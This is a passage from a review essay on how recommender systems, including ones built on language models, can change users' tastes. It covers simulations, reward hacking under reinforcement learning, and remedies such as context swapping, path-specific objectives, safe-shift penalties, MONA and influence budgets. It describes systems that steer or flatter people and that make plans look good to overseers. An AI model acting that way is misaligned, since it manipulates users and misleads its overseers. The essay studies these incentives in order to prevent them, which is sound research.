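Later simulations start from real purchase histories and let users ignore the recommendations some of the time. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people across 1,561 product categories to simulate two years of shopping, with the recommender retrained monthly. It varied the *adoption rate*, the share of purchases that users pick from a recommended list of 20. Users picked the rest from a mix of generally popular products, products they had bought before and random unfamiliar ones.

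The effect on similarity depended on the recommender. Compared with no adoption, full adoption raised the average Jaccard index by 110 per cent under LightGCN, which recommended only the 20 most popular categories. Under NeuMF, a neural network that was also the most accurate recommender on the original data, it lowered the index by as much as 33 per cent. So accurate recommendations don't have to make people more alike. (The index here compares categories, so two people who both buy vitamins count as alike even if they choose different brands.)

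At the same time, under every recommender, each person's purchases were spread more evenly over the categories they bought. Most of the recommenders produced this combination of more varied individuals and less variety overall, known as the *diversity paradox*. The opposite combination is also possible. In the film simulation by Noordeh and colleagues, each user's recommendations narrowed, but that alone doesn't show that users became alike, because they could have narrowed to different kinds of film. The researchers tried to reverse the narrowing by altering one user's ratings in several ways, including giving random films high ratings, but none helped much.

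A follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), added listening data from the music site Last.fm and compared eight recommenders. Full adoption more than doubled user similarity under three of them on the Amazon data, but the largest rise on Last.fm was about 15 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the catalogue, since 366 listeners could choose from 9,254 artists, while 1,021 shoppers had only 1,448 items. The starting data also matter, since two of the three recommenders with the strongest effect on Amazon, BPR and SpectralCF, had produced only moderate convergence in the 2025 simulation. That simulation used a different selection of users from the same Amazon dataset.

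The follow-up also gives reason to doubt the paradox. At the end of the two years, people who relied more on recommendations usually had more varied consumption than people who relied on them less. But at any fixed adoption rate, individual variety shrank from month to month. The feedback loop, to which Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this decline, can't fully explain it, because they report the decline at every adoption rate they tested, including 0, where nobody follows a recommendation. The model of unaided choice, which favours popular and familiar items, must account for some of the decline.

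### Recommenders built on language models

Generative recommenders could plausibly make users either more or less alike. They generate a code for each item they recommend, and many items share parts of their codes, so a tendency to generate one part can affect a whole group of items. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, compared two such systems with two traditional ones on Amazon data. A language model simulated 4,905 users of office products and 19,412 users of toys and games. In each of 15 rounds, every user saw five items and picked one, and the recommender was then ready for retraining on the new choices.

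The table gives the average Jaccard index between users' recommended lists in the last round. Two lists of five items have an index of 0.11 if they share one item and 0.25 if they share two.

| Recommender | Type | Office products | Toys and games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec | Generative, built on a language model | 0.064 | 0.057 |

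Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally homogenize users less. The office results support this, but on toys and games OneRec ended with the most similar lists. Its index started at about 0.048 and jumped to 0.103 in the fourth round before falling back. With two systems of each type and two catalogues, the results are better evidence about these particular systems than about generative recommenders in general. Unlike the earlier simulations, which compared users' choices, the index compares what users saw.

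These generative systems learned only by imitating past choices. Adding reinforcement learning can narrow the range of recommendations, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*. They trained a small language model on Amazon purchase histories, then rewarded it for recommending items that a separate, traditional recommender scored highly for the user. After the reinforcement learning, the number of different items that the model ranked first for at least one user fell by 36 to 80 per cent across two catalogues and two ways of encoding items.

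To find the cause, they split each score into the item's average score across all users and the current user's deviation from that average, and trained on each part separately. The table shows the results for one of the encodings. The hit rate is the share of users whose actual next purchase was among the model's top ten recommendations.

| Reward | Beauty: different first items | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: different first items | Sports: hit rate |
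|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 8.5% | 840 | 4.7% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.4% | 169 | 4.2% |
| Item's average only | 32 | 3.2% | 15 | 3.1% |
| User's deviation only | 1,830 | 8.1% | 699 | 4.3% |
| Deviation, rescaled for each item | 1,915 | 8.2% | 1,652 | 4.6% |

The average part of the score rewards the same items whoever the user is, so it pushes the model towards recommending those items to everyone. Removing it broadened the recommendations, while accuracy fell slightly on the beauty catalogue and rose slightly on the sports one. The traditional recommender did not cause the narrowness, since it put 3,407 different items first when it ranked the beauty catalogue directly.

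The beauty result with the full score also shows how overall accuracy can hide the narrowing. The overall hit rate hardly changed, but the rate for users whose next purchase was an item of middling popularity fell by 9 to 56 per cent across the four settings. As in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, the harm fell mainly on people whose choices were less common. Li and colleagues tested the model on fixed purchase records, so this narrowing arose without feedback from users. If a company deployed such a model and retrained it on the resulting purchases, algorithmic confounding could add to the narrowing.

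Users can grow more alike within groups while the groups move apart, in which case the average similarity across all pairs of users may barely change. Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, simulated the repeated retraining of recommenders that use language models and found that the recommenders could amplify popularity bias and gradually polarize what users saw. By default, the simulated users consumed everything the system recommended, which probably makes the feedback stronger than it would be with real people.

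### Why similar users are easier to predict

Similarity is harmless when it comes from shared tastes or from a system that has found something many people enjoy. The ideal recommender gives similar people similar items, and the random one avoids excess similarity without serving people well. But on a real platform nobody knows what the ideal recommendations would have been, so a rise in the Jaccard index can't show by itself whether people are better or worse off.

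Similarity between users can make prediction easier, whatever its cause. Suppose that on a neutral page, half of all users choose A over B 80 per cent of the time, and the other half choose B over A just as often. A system that can't distinguish the two groups predicts correctly half the time. One that assigns 70 per cent of users to the right group predicts correctly 62 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62). Now suppose that putting A first for everyone leads both groups to choose A 80 per cent of the time. A system with no information about individual users can then predict A every time and be right 80 per cent of the time, though half the users now mostly get the item they like less.

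Users who behave alike are not necessarily easier to predict. If the new page led everyone to choose A half the time, users would be equally alike, but no system could predict their choices better than a coin toss. Similarity makes prediction easier when people converge on a few items, or when the system has so little data about each person that it has to rely on what others do.

In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, none of the recommenders is rewarded for making people alike. Each one ranks items by its current estimates, so the homogenization is a by-product of training on confounded data. But if homogenization also makes users more predictable, it lowers the system's error on the population that the system has produced, which is a gain from steering. As in the coin example, choosing between recommenders by their live accuracy could then favour the ones that homogenize people most.

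## Removing the incentive or penalising the change

Developers can train a recommender so that it gains nothing from changing its users, or they can leave that incentive in place and lower its score whenever users change in ways that nobody has approved. Removing the incentive doesn't require a judgement about which tastes are good, but it doesn't address accidental changes. Penalties can cover those too, though someone has to decide which changes to penalise.

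### Rotating learners between environments

One way to remove a learner's incentive to change its environment is to give the benefit to a different learner. In *context swapping*, Krueger and colleagues train several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and move every learner to another copy after each step. If a learner gives up some reward to improve its copy, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit.

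The prisoner's dilemma test shows why this should work. Let p be a learner's own rate of cooperation, and q the rate of whoever acted in that copy just before. The learner's average reward is

q − p/2 − 1/2.

Without swapping, q equals p, so learners that cooperate more outscore the others. With swapping, q belongs to a different learner, so each learner's reward falls as it cooperates more. An outer loop that copies the highest scorers therefore favours defection.

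Swapping reduced the failures in both unit tests to about the level of learners without an outer loop, and every Q-learning run now passed. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where up to 20 per cent of actions were still cooperative. This may be because each learner in a fixed rotation always takes over from the same neighbour. In a small population, that neighbour may well be a copy of the learner, which makes q resemble p again.

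On the simulated news site, swapping didn't help. When Krueger and colleagues combined it with population-based training, the audience and its interests changed about as fast and as far as before. Without population-based training, swapping mainly made learning harder. They conclude that the method doesn't suit this environment, because the copies start with the same users but diverge, so the best recommendation in one may be poor in another.

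In their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues give a more general diagnosis. They treat swapping as a rough way of judging a learner in a world it hasn't influenced. Ideally, that world would match the learner's current one in everything except the influence of the decision under test. Swapping falls short of this in two ways:

- A learner comes back to the same copy after a full rotation, so the incentive is weaker but still there.
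- The copies diverge from the start and never return to a common point, so a learner moves into worlds with quite different histories.

This fits the difference between the experiments. The prisoner's dilemma depends only on the previous action, so its copies can never differ much, whereas every recommendation on the news site has a lasting effect.

Swapping may also have failed because it removes only a learner's private benefit from changing users. If most of the change on the news site was a by-product of showing people what they liked, it would have continued even if swapping had removed that benefit completely.

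### Scoring an action without its effect on tastes

Farquhar and colleagues propose removing the incentive by changing how the system is scored. They describe delicate parts of the world as both *subtle* (hard to write a reward for) and easy to harm deliberately. Tastes and political views may be subtle because no ranking of them is right, or because nobody trusts the designers to write one. A market price may be subtle because the law forbids a trading program to aim at a particular price, even if its owners know exactly which price they would like.

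A *path-specific objective* scores an action only by effects that don't run through the delicate part of the world. Let Z be the delicate part and *d* some default action. The score of an action *a* is the total reward expected if *a* had its usual effects on everything else, while Z developed as it would have after *d*:

score(*a*) = E[total reward after *a*, with Z as it would be after *d*].

In the two-topic example, let Z be the user's tastes and let *d* be showing topic A. The imagined user never comes to like B more, so B is worth 0.4 clicks in every round and A is worth 0.5. The system therefore shows A, whatever its discount factor. Unlike a myopic learner, it can still plan for future effects that don't come from changing the user's tastes, such as good service bringing people back to the site.

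Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, next to a river. The agent can take the long path, try the short one or push the person into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long path | Reward 1, then the episode ends | Reward 1, then the episode ends |
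| Short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, then the episode ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, and the person falls in | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges the person out of the way and then takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. For the restricted agent, the delicate part of the world is the person's position, and the default is that the person stays put. The agent therefore calculates that barging won't clear the path, so it goes the long way round and gets a reward of 1. The lower reward is intended, because the reward function never included the person's interests.

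Here, a designer could also have penalised the agent 11 points for barging, which would lower the standard agent's total to −1. But that works only if the designer knows in advance what to penalise, and nobody can list all the changes of taste that should be penalised.

The restricted agent has no incentive to keep the person dry either. If the person is already in the river, it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a restricted agent that acted at random 10 per cent of the time and so sometimes barged by accident. When that happened, it took the short path, and its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting 11 for each barge. They regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases. In a recommender, it would mean that if a random trial of topic B happened to raise the user's interest, the system could still show B from then on.

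### Choosing the imagined tastes

To use such an objective, a developer has to say how the delicate part would have developed otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines:

- With a *policy baseline*, the developer picks a policy they trust and simulates how tastes would develop under it. This is the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- With a *state baseline*, the developer writes down a rule for how tastes usually develop, such as a favourite topic slowly becoming more of a favourite.
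- With a *fixed state*, the developer assumes that tastes stay as they were at some recorded moment, which is reasonable if they change little.

Whichever baseline the developer chooses, the imagined tastes must not depend on the action being scored, or the incentive returns.

The *frozen preference model* designed by Everitt and colleagues, which rewards predicted clicks instead of actual ones, is an example of the fixed state. Kasirzadeh and Evans objected that it ignores changes people make for their own reasons. A developer can meet this objection by freezing a new model before each decision, as the ice-cream agent does when it records where the person is now. But the system then also builds on any changes it has caused by accident, whereas freezing the model only once protects the person's original tastes.

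These scores are hard to estimate. When effects take more than one step, experiments can't identify the scores without further assumptions, because no experiment can show people a new feed while their tastes develop as they would have under the old one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore compute the scores in simulation. They add that a real developer would have to draw the causal graph correctly, find a way to observe people's tastes, and make a moral decision about what counts as delicate.

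### The news site again

Farquhar and colleagues then returned to the simulated news site. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, reasoning that a site shouldn't try to change what people want but may earn their return visits through good service. The learners trained as before, but the outer loop now selected them by how well they would have done with users whose interests followed the baseline. For the policy baseline, the trusted policy recommended articles at random.

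Averaged over 100 random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. The recommenders stayed about as accurate as with ordinary selection, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. The mix of users shifted as much as before, because nothing in the new score discouraged it. Krueger and colleagues suspected that selection exploits changes in the mix of users more readily than changes in their interests. A developer worried about a site driving away its less predictable users would have to treat the mix of users as delicate too.

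The simulated users' interests still drifted under all three baselines, and drifted somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random, because these users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows each type of user the same topic, so it changes their interests faster than a random one does, whether or not it gains from doing so.

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *stable* if influence that doesn't aim at it is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. Removing the incentive protects people only if their tastes and views are stable. Political views might be, since most people are already exposed to influences that pull in many directions. But if the articles that most interest someone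 would also radicalise them, a system that recommends those articles will radicalise them even if it has no incentive to.

Stability is difficult to prove, but a single bad case disproves it. The feedback loops that Jiang and colleagues described are such cases if real users behave like the simulated ones. A developer would then have to weaken the loop, for example by continually adding new items, or measure the changes in users and penalise the system for them.

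### Learning how users change from logs

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues penalise the change in users' preferences, and they want developers to measure it before deployment. Their method starts with a platform's existing records of the lists people saw and the items they picked. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. A *choice model*, a formula for how preferences turn into choices, then converts this estimate into the probability that the user will pick each item on the next list. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones.

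To test a new policy, the developer runs it on simulated users:

1. The network estimates a user's preferences from the history so far.
2. The new policy composes a list.
3. The simulation draws a choice from the predicted probabilities.
4. The list and the choice become part of the history, and the cycle repeats.

Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of how the policy would change people. A second version of the method estimates what users were like when they first arrived and how they would have developed under another policy from the beginning. This is useful because earlier recommenders have already influenced the people in the logs.

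The developer has to supply the choice model, because without one the same clicks could reflect many different combinations of tastes and habits of choosing. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates stayed fairly accurate when the choice model was somewhat wrong. The errors also made predictions of users' choices worse, and a real platform could check those predictions, although it could never check the preferences themselves.

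### Safe shifts

A developer who can forecast a change in users' preferences still has to judge whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues choose two reference paths that they are willing to trust, called *safe shifts*, and treat anything far from them as suspect, without trying to define good changes. On the first path the user keeps their initial preferences, and on the second they undergo "natural" shifts. Ideally, these are the shifts that would occur if the user could see the entire catalogue and had full control over their own tastes. No such user exists, so Carroll and colleagues approximate natural shifts by simulating a user whose feed is random.

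The distance between the actual path and a safe one is the value of the user's chosen items under their actual preferences, minus the value of the same items under the preferences they would have had on the safe path, summed over time. The distance is large if users love what they choose but would have hated it on the safe path. Maximising engagement minus these distances amounts to maximising a weighted sum of three scores for the same items, one each under the user's actual, initial and natural preferences.

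The three scores below cover ten rounds of the two-topic example, with each item's value equal to its probability of being clicked. A random feed gives the user an even chance of seeing B in each round.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Always show A | Always show B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| Initial | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Under a random feed | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Sum | 15.0 | 20.5 |

With equal weights, the penalised system still shows B and changes the user. Only the initial preferences count against B. Without the random feed, the initial preferences would need more than 3.5 times the weight of actual engagement for the system to choose A. With the random feed included, they would need even more, because a random feed would soon have introduced the user to B anyway.

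### A world where some tastes pay better

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could compare the estimates with true preferences only in simulation. In the simulation, tastes and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user ranges from 1, if it points the same way as their tastes, to −1, if it points the opposite way. Users' tastes gradually shift towards those they expect their feed to satisfy, and they predict their future feed from what is common in the current one.

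The simulation makes some tastes more predictable than others. Users' choices depend on each item's value multiplied by a consistency factor, which peaks at 1 for tastes at 80 degrees and at 4 for tastes at 270 degrees. Given a choice between an item that matches their tastes perfectly and one at a right angle to them, users pick the better match 73 per cent of the time with a factor of 1 and 98 per cent of the time with a factor of 4. A recommender can therefore get more engagement from people whose tastes lie near 270 degrees.

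All the users' tastes started near 130 degrees. Under a random feed, they spread out and drifted mostly towards the nearby peak at 80. The long-horizon recommender drove them to the more profitable peak at 270, and the myopic one did the same to a lesser extent.

The table shows total scores when training and evaluation both used the simulated users' true rules. The penalised versions weighted the three scores equally.

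| Preferences used to judge the items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon system had the highest engagement of the four systems. But the items its users chose would have been worth nothing to them if they had kept their original tastes, and would have had negative value if they had developed the tastes that a random feed produces. Myopic training avoided results this bad but still scored far below the penalised long-horizon system under both sets of tastes.

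The penalised system's sum was high partly because it was the only long-horizon system trained to maximise that sum. The result shows that training can keep users near the chosen reference paths, but it does not show that users are better off there. Engagement was about 30 per cent lower than with the ordinary long-horizon system, and also lower than with the ordinary myopic one. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though a company would probably disagree.

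### Relying on a learned user model

A real platform doesn't know how its users change, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model learned from 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. They used this model both to train recommenders and to estimate the sums. The table compares the estimates with the true values.

| Recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on the true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
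| Penalised, trained on the true users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Ordinary, trained on the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The learned model ranked both penalised systems above both ordinary ones, which is the comparison a developer would care about most. Its only ranking error was to swap the two penalised systems, whose true sums were close. A recommender trained entirely on the learned model also did nearly as well with the true users as one trained on them directly.

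However, the model greatly overrated the ordinary systems, giving the one trained in simulation more than twice its true sum. These systems push users towards tastes that are rare in the logs, so the model has little data on those tastes, and its estimates are probably least reliable for the policies that change people most. In a closer comparison, errors of this size could lead to the wrong system being ranked first.

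The logs in this test also suited the method unusually well. The method has to predict what a random feed would do, and half the logs came from a policy that chose among many kinds of list at random. The other half came from a policy that showed a neutral mix 80 per cent of the time. A platform that has spent years optimising its feed has few such records and would have to show some people worse recommendations to collect more. Carroll and colleagues say that real preferences change in more complex ways and that they designed the test world so that a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive.

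### Is a random feed natural?

Ashton and Franklin find penalising the wrong kind of change promising but object to using a random feed as the standard. Nobody's tastes develop by sampling a catalogue at random. A random feed also influences users, in ways that depend on what the catalogue contains. If most of the videos on a site are about celebrities, a random feed is mostly about celebrities, and any interest in celebrities that it arouses counts as natural.

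Carroll and colleagues could reply that they chose the random feed because it removes the recommender's control over what people see, and that a developer can replace it or add other safe shifts. They also intend a large distance to prompt investigation of a policy, not to prove harm. This is a fair defence of the method as a warning system, but a weaker one once the distance becomes part of the training objective, because the system then avoids whatever the reference path excludes without anyone investigating.

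Kanwal and Tran argue that the right comparison depends on the setting. For a teaching system, it might be a human tutor, who is supposed to change what students care about. They also point out that a path without intervention is a poor standard for someone whose existing path involves addiction or violence.

### Do penalties freeze people?

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system that only minimised the distance from initial preferences would have an incentive to keep people as they are. They hope that combining this measure with engagement and natural shifts in preferences will prevent this. But the part of the combined score based on initial preferences still rewards the system for keeping tastes the same. Users pick items from a list according to their current tastes, so the system scores higher if they still pick what they would have wanted at the start.

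Under the penalised long-horizon system, people's choices scored 6.21 by their initial preferences but only 5.28 by their actual ones, so the feed suited their earlier preferences better. This hints at something like the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe in their 2024 paper, where a therapy chatbot might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought because the patient endorsed them at the start.

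Path-specific objectives are less open to this objection. The restricted agent doesn't gain from pushing the person into the river or from keeping them out of it, and a recommender trained in the same way doesn't gain from changing tastes or preserving them. But these objectives don't protect against accidental change. Developers therefore have to decide whether they worry more about changing users' tastes by accident or about holding them in place, and the answer may differ between a music service and a news feed for teenagers.

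### Wishes about one's own wishes

Ashton and Franklin's main objection to both path-specific objectives and penalties is that neither accounts for *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences. One person may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, and another may dislike exercise but wish they liked it. A feed could make the second person keener on exercise, as they wish, or strengthen the first person's taste for such films, against their wishes. Causal analysis can't distinguish these cases, because in both the feed changes a taste.

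People also tend to welcome changes in their preferences that come from learning or experience they sought out, and to resent the same changes if somebody else engineered them without permission. *Moral Change or Noise?*, a 2025 paper on training AI with moral judgements that shift over time, similarly concludes that a later judgement may deserve more weight if it came from careful thought about all the information. But the developer has to know how the change came about to tell whether it did.

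The 2024 paper's comparison of Bob and Diana supports this objection, since a rule that uses only scores and transitions can't distinguish their cases. Meta-preferences are a natural candidate for the missing information, and they tend to be steadier than ordinary preferences. For example, a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to eat well.

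Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent by warning people before it shows them something likely to change their tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show people what it has inferred about them. If it has inferred that someone likes 1970s musicals, that person could confirm this or say that the clicks behind the inference were an anomaly.

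Warning people about a change and asking whether they accept it overlaps with the penalty method. The system has to predict the change to warn them, so it needs a user model like the one Carroll and colleagues learn from logs. The person's answer, rather than a comparison with the random feed, would then determine whether the change is acceptable.

But a system that needs consent has an incentive to influence the people who give it. As Ashton and Franklin admit, it could first change someone's meta-preferences, then get their permission to change their tastes. They don't know how easy that would be. A question can also affect the answer without being meant to. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people's stated preferences depend on how a question is worded and on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or price them.

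### Newer proposals

Some recent proposals let a system account for later effects only through somebody else's judgement. In MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar and colleagues (2025) train a system on the current step's reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Suppose the overseer in the two-topic example thinks the user would be glad to discover B and adds a bonus of 0.2 for showing it. B then scores 0.6 against 0.5 for A, so the system shows B. Without the bonus, it shows A. The user's tastes may still change, but the system aims at a change only if the overseer has approved of it in advance.

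Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained with myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) has no control incentive over later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates a control incentive over all of them. The result depends on the overseer approving each step based on a forecast of its effects. If the overseer instead waits to see what happens before rewarding the step, the incentive to set up later gains can return. Pinterest credits an image with the saves that follow it, so its system is not a form of MONA, even though it also optimises one step at a time.

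MONA doesn't stop a chatbot from flattering people, because flattery is rewarded within a single reply. The system also has an incentive to make its plans look good to the overseer, which is a serious problem if the overseer is the user whose judgement needs protecting. And it can't learn good long-term strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

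Kanwal and Tran (2026) would instead give each system an *influence budget*. At every step, the developer measures the distance between the preferences expected under the system and those expected under a baseline policy. The total distance may not exceed the budget, and no single distance may exceed a cap. If the baseline in the two-topic example is to show A always, then always showing B produces a distance of 0.5 in each of the last nine of ten rounds, or 4.5 in total. A system that waits until the ninth round to show B uses only 0.5 of its budget, but the user's preferences end up changed just as much. A low enough cap would rule out both strategies.

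The distance compares *average* preferences, which could hide large changes within groups of users. In the experiment by Kasirzadeh and Evans, for example, left-wing and right-wing users moved in opposite directions, so their average might hardly have changed. Developers would have to compute the distance separately for each kind of user to detect these changes.

Kanwal and Tran combine the budget with a requirement that people endorse the change in retrospect. This would catch changes that people come to regret. But it relies on the person's judgement after the change, and Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his conversion, so the budget is the main safeguard in such cases. The proposal is purely theoretical, and Kanwal and Tran leave others to settle the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the choice of baseline.

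Other researchers want recommenders to influence users in beneficial ways. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that accounts for how its recommendations change people's interest in harmful content. The system balances clicks against harm, and it did better than the alternatives on both in a simulation that started from real film data. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) goes further with a system that estimates which kinds of content and behaviour affect each user's mood the next day, then rewards the recommender for choices that are both engaging and emotionally beneficial.

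These designs give the system an incentive to change people and depend on the designers to choose the right direction. That seems defensible for content that almost everyone agrees is harmful. Mood is a riskier target, since a system could raise it by hiding upsetting news the user would want to know.

Users can also limit the drift themselves by ignoring some recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who do this in a social network. Users don't need the platform's cooperation to do this, but they have to notice the drift and give up some recommendations they would have enjoyed.

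Remedies can also have side effects when the recommender keeps learning. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a temporary campaign that a platform ran for the public good as part of its content moderation. The campaign changed what people did on the platform. The recommender learned from that behaviour and adjusted their feeds, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign ended. The researchers conclude that platforms should judge such measures by their long-term effects on the whole system, because anything that changes what users do also changes the recommender's training data.

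## What measurements on real users show

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argued that click-maximising feeds had learned to make their users' politics more extreme. He reasoned that people with more extreme views click more predictably, so pushing users towards those views gets more clicks. He counted a resurgence of fascism among the results.

Sceptics agree that a capable enough system would make its users more predictable or easier to satisfy, but doubt that the feeds of 2019 did. Changing people is hard, so any gain from it would probably be small next to the gain from predicting them better, and might be indistinguishable from noise. Sceptics also argue that extreme content fills feeds because it gets clicks immediately. Training would therefore favour it even if it changed nobody's politics, and any radicalisation would be a by-product.

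Both accounts predict much the same feed, and possibly the same changes in users. To confirm Russell's claim, researchers would have to establish four things:

1. The feed changes what people want, as well as what they see and choose.
2. The change makes them easier to predict or please.
3. The system's score rises because of the change.
4. Training favoured the system's behaviour because of that gain.

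A myopic recommender that found a profitable change by chance could meet the first three conditions, so only the fourth distinguishes Russell's claim from the sceptics' view that the change is a by-product. Nearly all the measurements on real users concern the first condition.

### How far a platform can move clicks

Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of how far a platform can move its users. Let z(u) be the data that user u produces now, and z_f(u) the data that the same user would produce if the platform made some change f to its algorithm. The platform's *performative power* is

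P = the largest value, over all available changes f, of the average over users of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where dist is a distance between the two sets of data. An investigator can choose data and a distance to suit the question, such as clicks, purchases or hours of viewing.

In their survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect this measure with steering. Under suitable conditions, the performative risk of a model that fits current data as well as possible exceeds that of the performative optimum by at most a constant times P. If P is zero, the platform can only learn about its users. A large P makes gains from steering possible but doesn't show that there are any.

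Because P is a maximum, the measured effect of any one change gives a lower bound on P. Hardt and colleagues take such a bound from an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing. Advertisements in the second slot got about 0.023 clicks per showing, so the move raised clicks by 21 per cent.

For ordinary search results the effect can be much larger. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran a randomised experiment with a browser extension that rearranged the results people saw. Consistently ranking the top result lower could cost it as much as 66 per cent of its clicks. They then estimated what this could mean for a price-comparison site that competes with Google's own. Suppose 80 per cent of the site's search traffic comes from Google, and 70 per cent of those visits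 happen while the site is in one of the top two positions. If the effect in second place is a fifth smaller, and one cautiously applies that smaller figure to both positions, Google can influence

0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30,

or about 30 per cent of the site's traffic.

This is a lot of power over clicks, but it doesn't meet the first condition. Someone who clicks on a result because it is at the top probably wants the same thing as before, and would go back to the old result if the old order returned.

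*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial on Spotify using a shelf called "Podcasts to try", which stayed in the second slot of the app's home screen. One group of users saw podcasts chosen from their music listening, and the other saw podcasts popular with people of similar age and background. Personalisation increased podcast streams by 29 per cent. It also reduced the variety of each person's podcasts by 11.5 per cent, while the variety across all users rose by 6 per cent. Users' listening therefore became less alike, whereas several of the homogenization simulations found that it became more alike.

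The personalised shelf also affected what people played from other parts of the app, which the experiment did not change. That suggests some of the effect outlasted the recommendation. But a person who finds a good podcast on the shelf will naturally play the next episode from somewhere else. Returning to a new podcast in this way is a change in preferences in the broad sense, and it is also what most people want from a recommender.

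*Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) covers a longer period, using data from the film site MovieLens. It uses the tags that users attach to films to measure how different the films were from one another. The range of films that the site recommended narrowed slightly over time. However, people who took the recommendations narrowed their viewing less than people who ignored them, and gave higher ratings. In a summary titled *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*, Nguyen describes comparing the two groups at the start and end of their rating histories. This comparison helps account for differences that existed from the start, but people were not randomly assigned to the groups. Curious viewers may be more likely both to follow recommendations and to keep their tastes broad.

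### Ratings that follow the prediction

The most direct evidence that a recommender can make people look more predictable comes from laboratory experiments on star ratings. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) review this work, much of it their own, in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*. In a typical experiment, researchers secretly raise or lower the system's predicted rating for a television show. People see the altered prediction, watch the show, and then rate it from one to five stars. For every star the researchers add or subtract, people's own ratings move by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. The same thing happens with films, songs and jokes.

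When participants could name their own price for a song, an extra star in its predicted rating also raised what they would pay by almost 20 per cent, even though they had to listen to a sample first.

Suppose a viewer would have given a show three stars, but the system predicts four and the viewer, after seeing the prediction, gives it 3.35. The system's error falls from 1 star to 0.65, and its squared error from 1 to 0.42, although it has learned nothing about the viewer. In this narrow setting, the evidence supports the second and third conditions, because people's reported ratings become easier to predict and a system scored on accuracy benefits.

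It is less clear whether this gives the system an incentive to distort its predictions. Suppose a correct prediction leaves the viewer's rating unchanged, and each star of error moves the rating 0.35 stars toward the prediction. Every error then shrinks by 35%, so the system still scores best by predicting the rating the viewer would have given anyway. Showing predictions would improve measured accuracy, however, so a company that compared two versions of its site on that measure would favour the one that displays them.

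This doesn't confirm Russell's claim, for two reasons. Adomavicius and colleagues say that little research has looked at whether the effect persists, even for a day, so people may be changing their answers without changing their tastes. The effect also seems to depend on showing people an explicit number. When people saw a list of top recommendations without predicted ratings, the researchers found no discernible bias, and most social media feeds resemble that list. The researchers also tested seven ways of displaying predicted ratings. Graphical displays reduced the effect, but none of the seven removed it entirely.

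### Slanted videos and political opinions

Russell used politics as his example, and the largest experiments have also been about politics. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, on a video site the researchers built to look like YouTube.

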